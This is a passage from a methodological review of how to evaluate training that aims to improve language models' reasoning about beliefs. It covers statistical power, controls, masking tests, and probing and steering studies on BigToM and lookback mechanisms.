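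A low ratio might mean only that the new test leaves little room for improvement. Training another copy of the model directly on the new task is a good way to check this, as Qiu and colleagues did for web shopping. Zhong and colleagues trained a model directly on OpenToM and raised its score by 42.7 points. They selected different questions, but their result suggests that Sarangi and Salam's gain of 0.7 was small because little transferred, not because the test left little room for improvement.

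### How large a difference must be

A test is a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked, so part of every score is luck. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 60% accuracy on 600 questions, the standard error of a score is √(0.24 / 600) = 0.02, or 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is √2 times as large, or about 2.8 points. The two scores must therefore differ by about 5.5 points (1.96 × 2.8) to be distinguishable by the usual 95% standard.

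On Sarangi and Salam's OpenToM test, which had 600 questions, none of the trained models differed from the untrained one by that much. The gain of 0.7 points after training on Hi-ToM is compatible with a true effect between a loss of 4.8 and a gain of 6.2. Dividing these limits by 38.5 gives a transfer ratio between about −0.12 and 0.16. Detecting a 2-point difference this way would require about 4,600 questions per model.

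Comparing the two models' answers question by question reduces the number of questions needed. Both models answer the same questions, so one can ignore those that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose that, out of 600 questions, training corrects 32 answers and makes 28 correct answers wrong. The net gain is 4 questions, or 0.7 points, with a standard error of about √60 / 600, or 1.3 points. A gain of about 2.5 points would then be large enough to distinguish from chance. McNemar's test uses this idea, but it requires each model's answer to every question, which published totals don't include.

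The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. KaBLE has 13 questions about each claim, and a model that misunderstands a claim may get several of them wrong. A thousand such questions about 77 claims carry less information than a thousand questions about different claims.

Training also adds random variation, because the same procedure gives different models when it starts from different random numbers. In *Mind the Gap*, three runs of direct preference optimisation gave F1 scores of 0.152, 0.344 and 0.398, and a developer who trained only once could have reported any of these. Two methods that used a measure of how far the speakers' beliefs diverged during training varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.023 and 0.009 over three runs. Asking more test questions doesn't reduce this variation, so the developer has to repeat the training as well.

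### What to compare the trained model with

A comparison with the untrained model is fair only if that model has a good prompt. Otherwise, the training may get credit for gains that a prompt could have produced. In *Mind the Gap*, the untrained Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.410 when its prompt contained a summary of the relevant beliefs but no worked examples. The two best training methods scored 0.416 and 0.417. Adding five worked examples to the untrained model's prompt raised its score to 0.490 when the researchers chose examples of both misunderstanding and agreement, and to 0.510 when they picked examples at random. Prompting therefore improved the score more than training did, and the choice of examples made no clear difference.

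The second comparison is with a model trained on matched data that leaves out the skill being tested. The amount of data, the answer format and the number of updates should stay the same. For belief confirmation, a developer could use questions such as "The sign says that p. Does the sign say that p?" A sign has no beliefs, but the question has the same structure, and p can be false. If training on signs improved answers about believers as much as training on beliefs did, the model would have learned to answer the question as asked, and nothing specific to belief. Psychologists use a similar control with children, asking about an outdated photograph instead of a person's outdated belief.

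Like Gupta and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, *Mind the Gap* includes matched controls of this kind. A model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with the rejected replies taken from unrelated conversations, scored 0.282. Choosing the pairs according to whether the speakers' beliefs diverged raised the score to 0.344. Letting the size of the divergence affect the training directly raised it to 0.416 or 0.417, depending on the method. Information about beliefs therefore added more than 0.13 to the first model's score, but the whole procedure added less than 0.01 to the untrained model's. The researchers accept that the better methods mainly preserved an ability the model already had, while ordinary preference training damaged it.

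They also removed only the second-order beliefs (what each speaker thinks the other has understood) from the calculation. The score fell from 0.416 to 0.368 with one method and from 0.417 to 0.400 with the other. These figures come from single training runs, and the second difference is too small to rely on.

The developer should also look for abilities that the training has harmed. Lu and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning on false-belief stories brought mathematics scores close to zero, and nobody would have noticed from the belief scores. General exams would catch losses of that sort. After training on belief confirmation, the most important checks are on nearby skills:

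- verifying claims, both true and false
- correcting a user who asks whether her false belief is true
- attributing true beliefs as well as false ones
- rejecting the false claims from the training data when no user or story mentions them

### Removing the belief summary

*Mind the Gap* also tested whether its trained models could work out beliefs without help. The conversations come from the HCRC MapTask corpus, in which one person guides another along a route. The two have slightly different maps, and neither can see the other's. If the guide's map has two wheat fields and the follower's has one, they may talk about different fields without noticing. The model takes the part of one speaker and decides whether to carry on or ask for clarification.

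Before each conversation, the prompt contains a short summary of that speaker's beliefs, such as which wheat field she has in mind and which one she thinks her partner means. In the masking test, the researchers deleted this summary and left the conversation unchanged. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | With the summary | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.410 | 0.350 | −0.060 |
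| Ordinary preference training | 0.344 | 0.330 | −0.014 |
| Divergence changes the reward | 0.416 | 0.343 | −0.073 |
| Divergence changes how far the model may move | 0.417 | 0.349 | −0.068 |

If training had taught the models to infer these beliefs from the conversation, they should have needed the summary less than the untrained model did. Instead, removing the summary hurt the models trained with the two better methods slightly more than it hurt the untrained model, and without the summary they did no better than the untrained model. The researchers conclude that the models had not fully internalised the information. The model with ordinary preference training got only a little worse without the summary, but the summary had not helped it much to begin with.

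This does not prove that the training taught nothing about beliefs, for two reasons. Every training prompt had a summary, so a prompt without one was unfamiliar to the trained models, and some of their loss may come from that. The summaries may also contain hindsight, because GPT-5 helped to reconstruct the beliefs and could use later parts of the conversation, which often reveal misunderstandings. In that case, nobody could recover all the missing information from the conversation so far.

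The researchers could also train another model without summaries and see whether it still learns the task. They could replace one of the original model's summaries with one that gives different beliefs and check whether its decision changes to match.

Masking is easy to apply to belief confirmation. If the developer deletes "I believe that p" and leaves only "Do I believe that p?", the right answer becomes "undeterminable". A model that still says "yes" isn't using the user's statement.

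### What internal evidence adds

A model's behaviour doesn't always show how it reached its answer, so researchers can also look for a representation of someone's belief in the model's activations and then alter it, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did for their four requirements. Two studies of models without special training on belief show what this can reveal.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang used stories from BigToM in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). In one, Noor fills a milk pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. After each story comes a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The researchers trained probes on Mistral 7B to read whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

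They trained a separate probe for each attention head, one of the many small units through which a model draws on earlier words. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not tell whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers could, with over 80% accuracy. Noor believes the oat milk statement in one version and the almond milk statement in the other, so the probe needs information about both what she saw and which milk the statement names.

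Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction that represented "Noor believes this, but it is false". The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. In the last column, a story counts only if the model was right on both versions.

| Model | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, unaltered | 95 | 33 | 31 |
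| Mistral 7B, altered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek 7B, unaltered | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek 7B, altered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

A random push of similar size made almost no difference, so the direction affects how the models answer. But the models became worse at stories where the character sees the change. DeepSeek's false-belief score rose by 27 points, but its score for both versions rose by only one, so the push mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Mistral improved on both measures. Testing only false beliefs would have suggested that both models had become much better at reasoning about other minds.

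The researchers also tested transfer inside the model by taking the direction they had found with questions about belief and applying it to questions about what the character would do next. Mistral's accuracy on both versions rose from 26% to 33%, and DeepSeek's from 31% to 37%. On questions that required inferring a belief from an action, Mistral's rose from 16% to 22% and DeepSeek's fell from 29% to 28%. The tasks therefore seem to share part of a representation, but applying the direction to a new task brought only modest gains.

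Other research suggests that models' representations of someone else's belief are fragile. In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto et al. (2024) found that these representations shifted with the wording of the prompt, even when the change should have helped. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that representations of the all-knowing reader's point of view are more stable. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that larger models and fine-tuned ones represent others' beliefs better. They used control tasks to check that the probes weren't merely finding accidental patterns.

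Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and traced the steps by which a model finds its answer. They mainly studied Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, without either seeing what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers propose that the model works as follows:

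1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find "second drink".
4. It goes back to the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test this, they gave the model another story in which the answer was "tea" and the tea came first. They then copied activations from the end of that prompt to the same place in the original prompt. Copying from any layer after the 56th changed the answer to "tea". Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which was not the answer to either story. The proposal predicts this result, because those layers should hold "first drink" rather than the name of a drink. Loose associations between words would not obviously produce "beer".

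Even so, this may be evidence about memory more than about belief. When neither person sees the other, Carla believes her cup holds what she put in it, so the same steps could answer "What did Carla pour?" The part specific to belief begins when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla. Prakash and colleagues found that the model then looks up further information about the person being observed, but they couldn't tell exactly what that information is from stories with two characters. They also used only questions that the model had answered correctly, 80 in each experiment, so the results don't explain its mistakes.

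A developer could probe and alter the model's representations of belief before and after training, using both familiar and new kinds of story. If altering the same representation changed the model's answers on both kinds, the model would probably be using the same method for both. If a probe could detect a character's belief from the model's representations of a new story but the model still answered wrongly, the training would have failed to make the model use information it already had.

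Internal evidence still depends on good test items, because researchers train and check probes with labels from a dataset. On Hi-ToM's stories, a probe for nested beliefs would have almost the same labels as a probe for the answer given by the dataset's shortcut, so its accuracy couldn't show which of the two the model represents. Researchers would need stories in which the belief and the shortcut give different answers.
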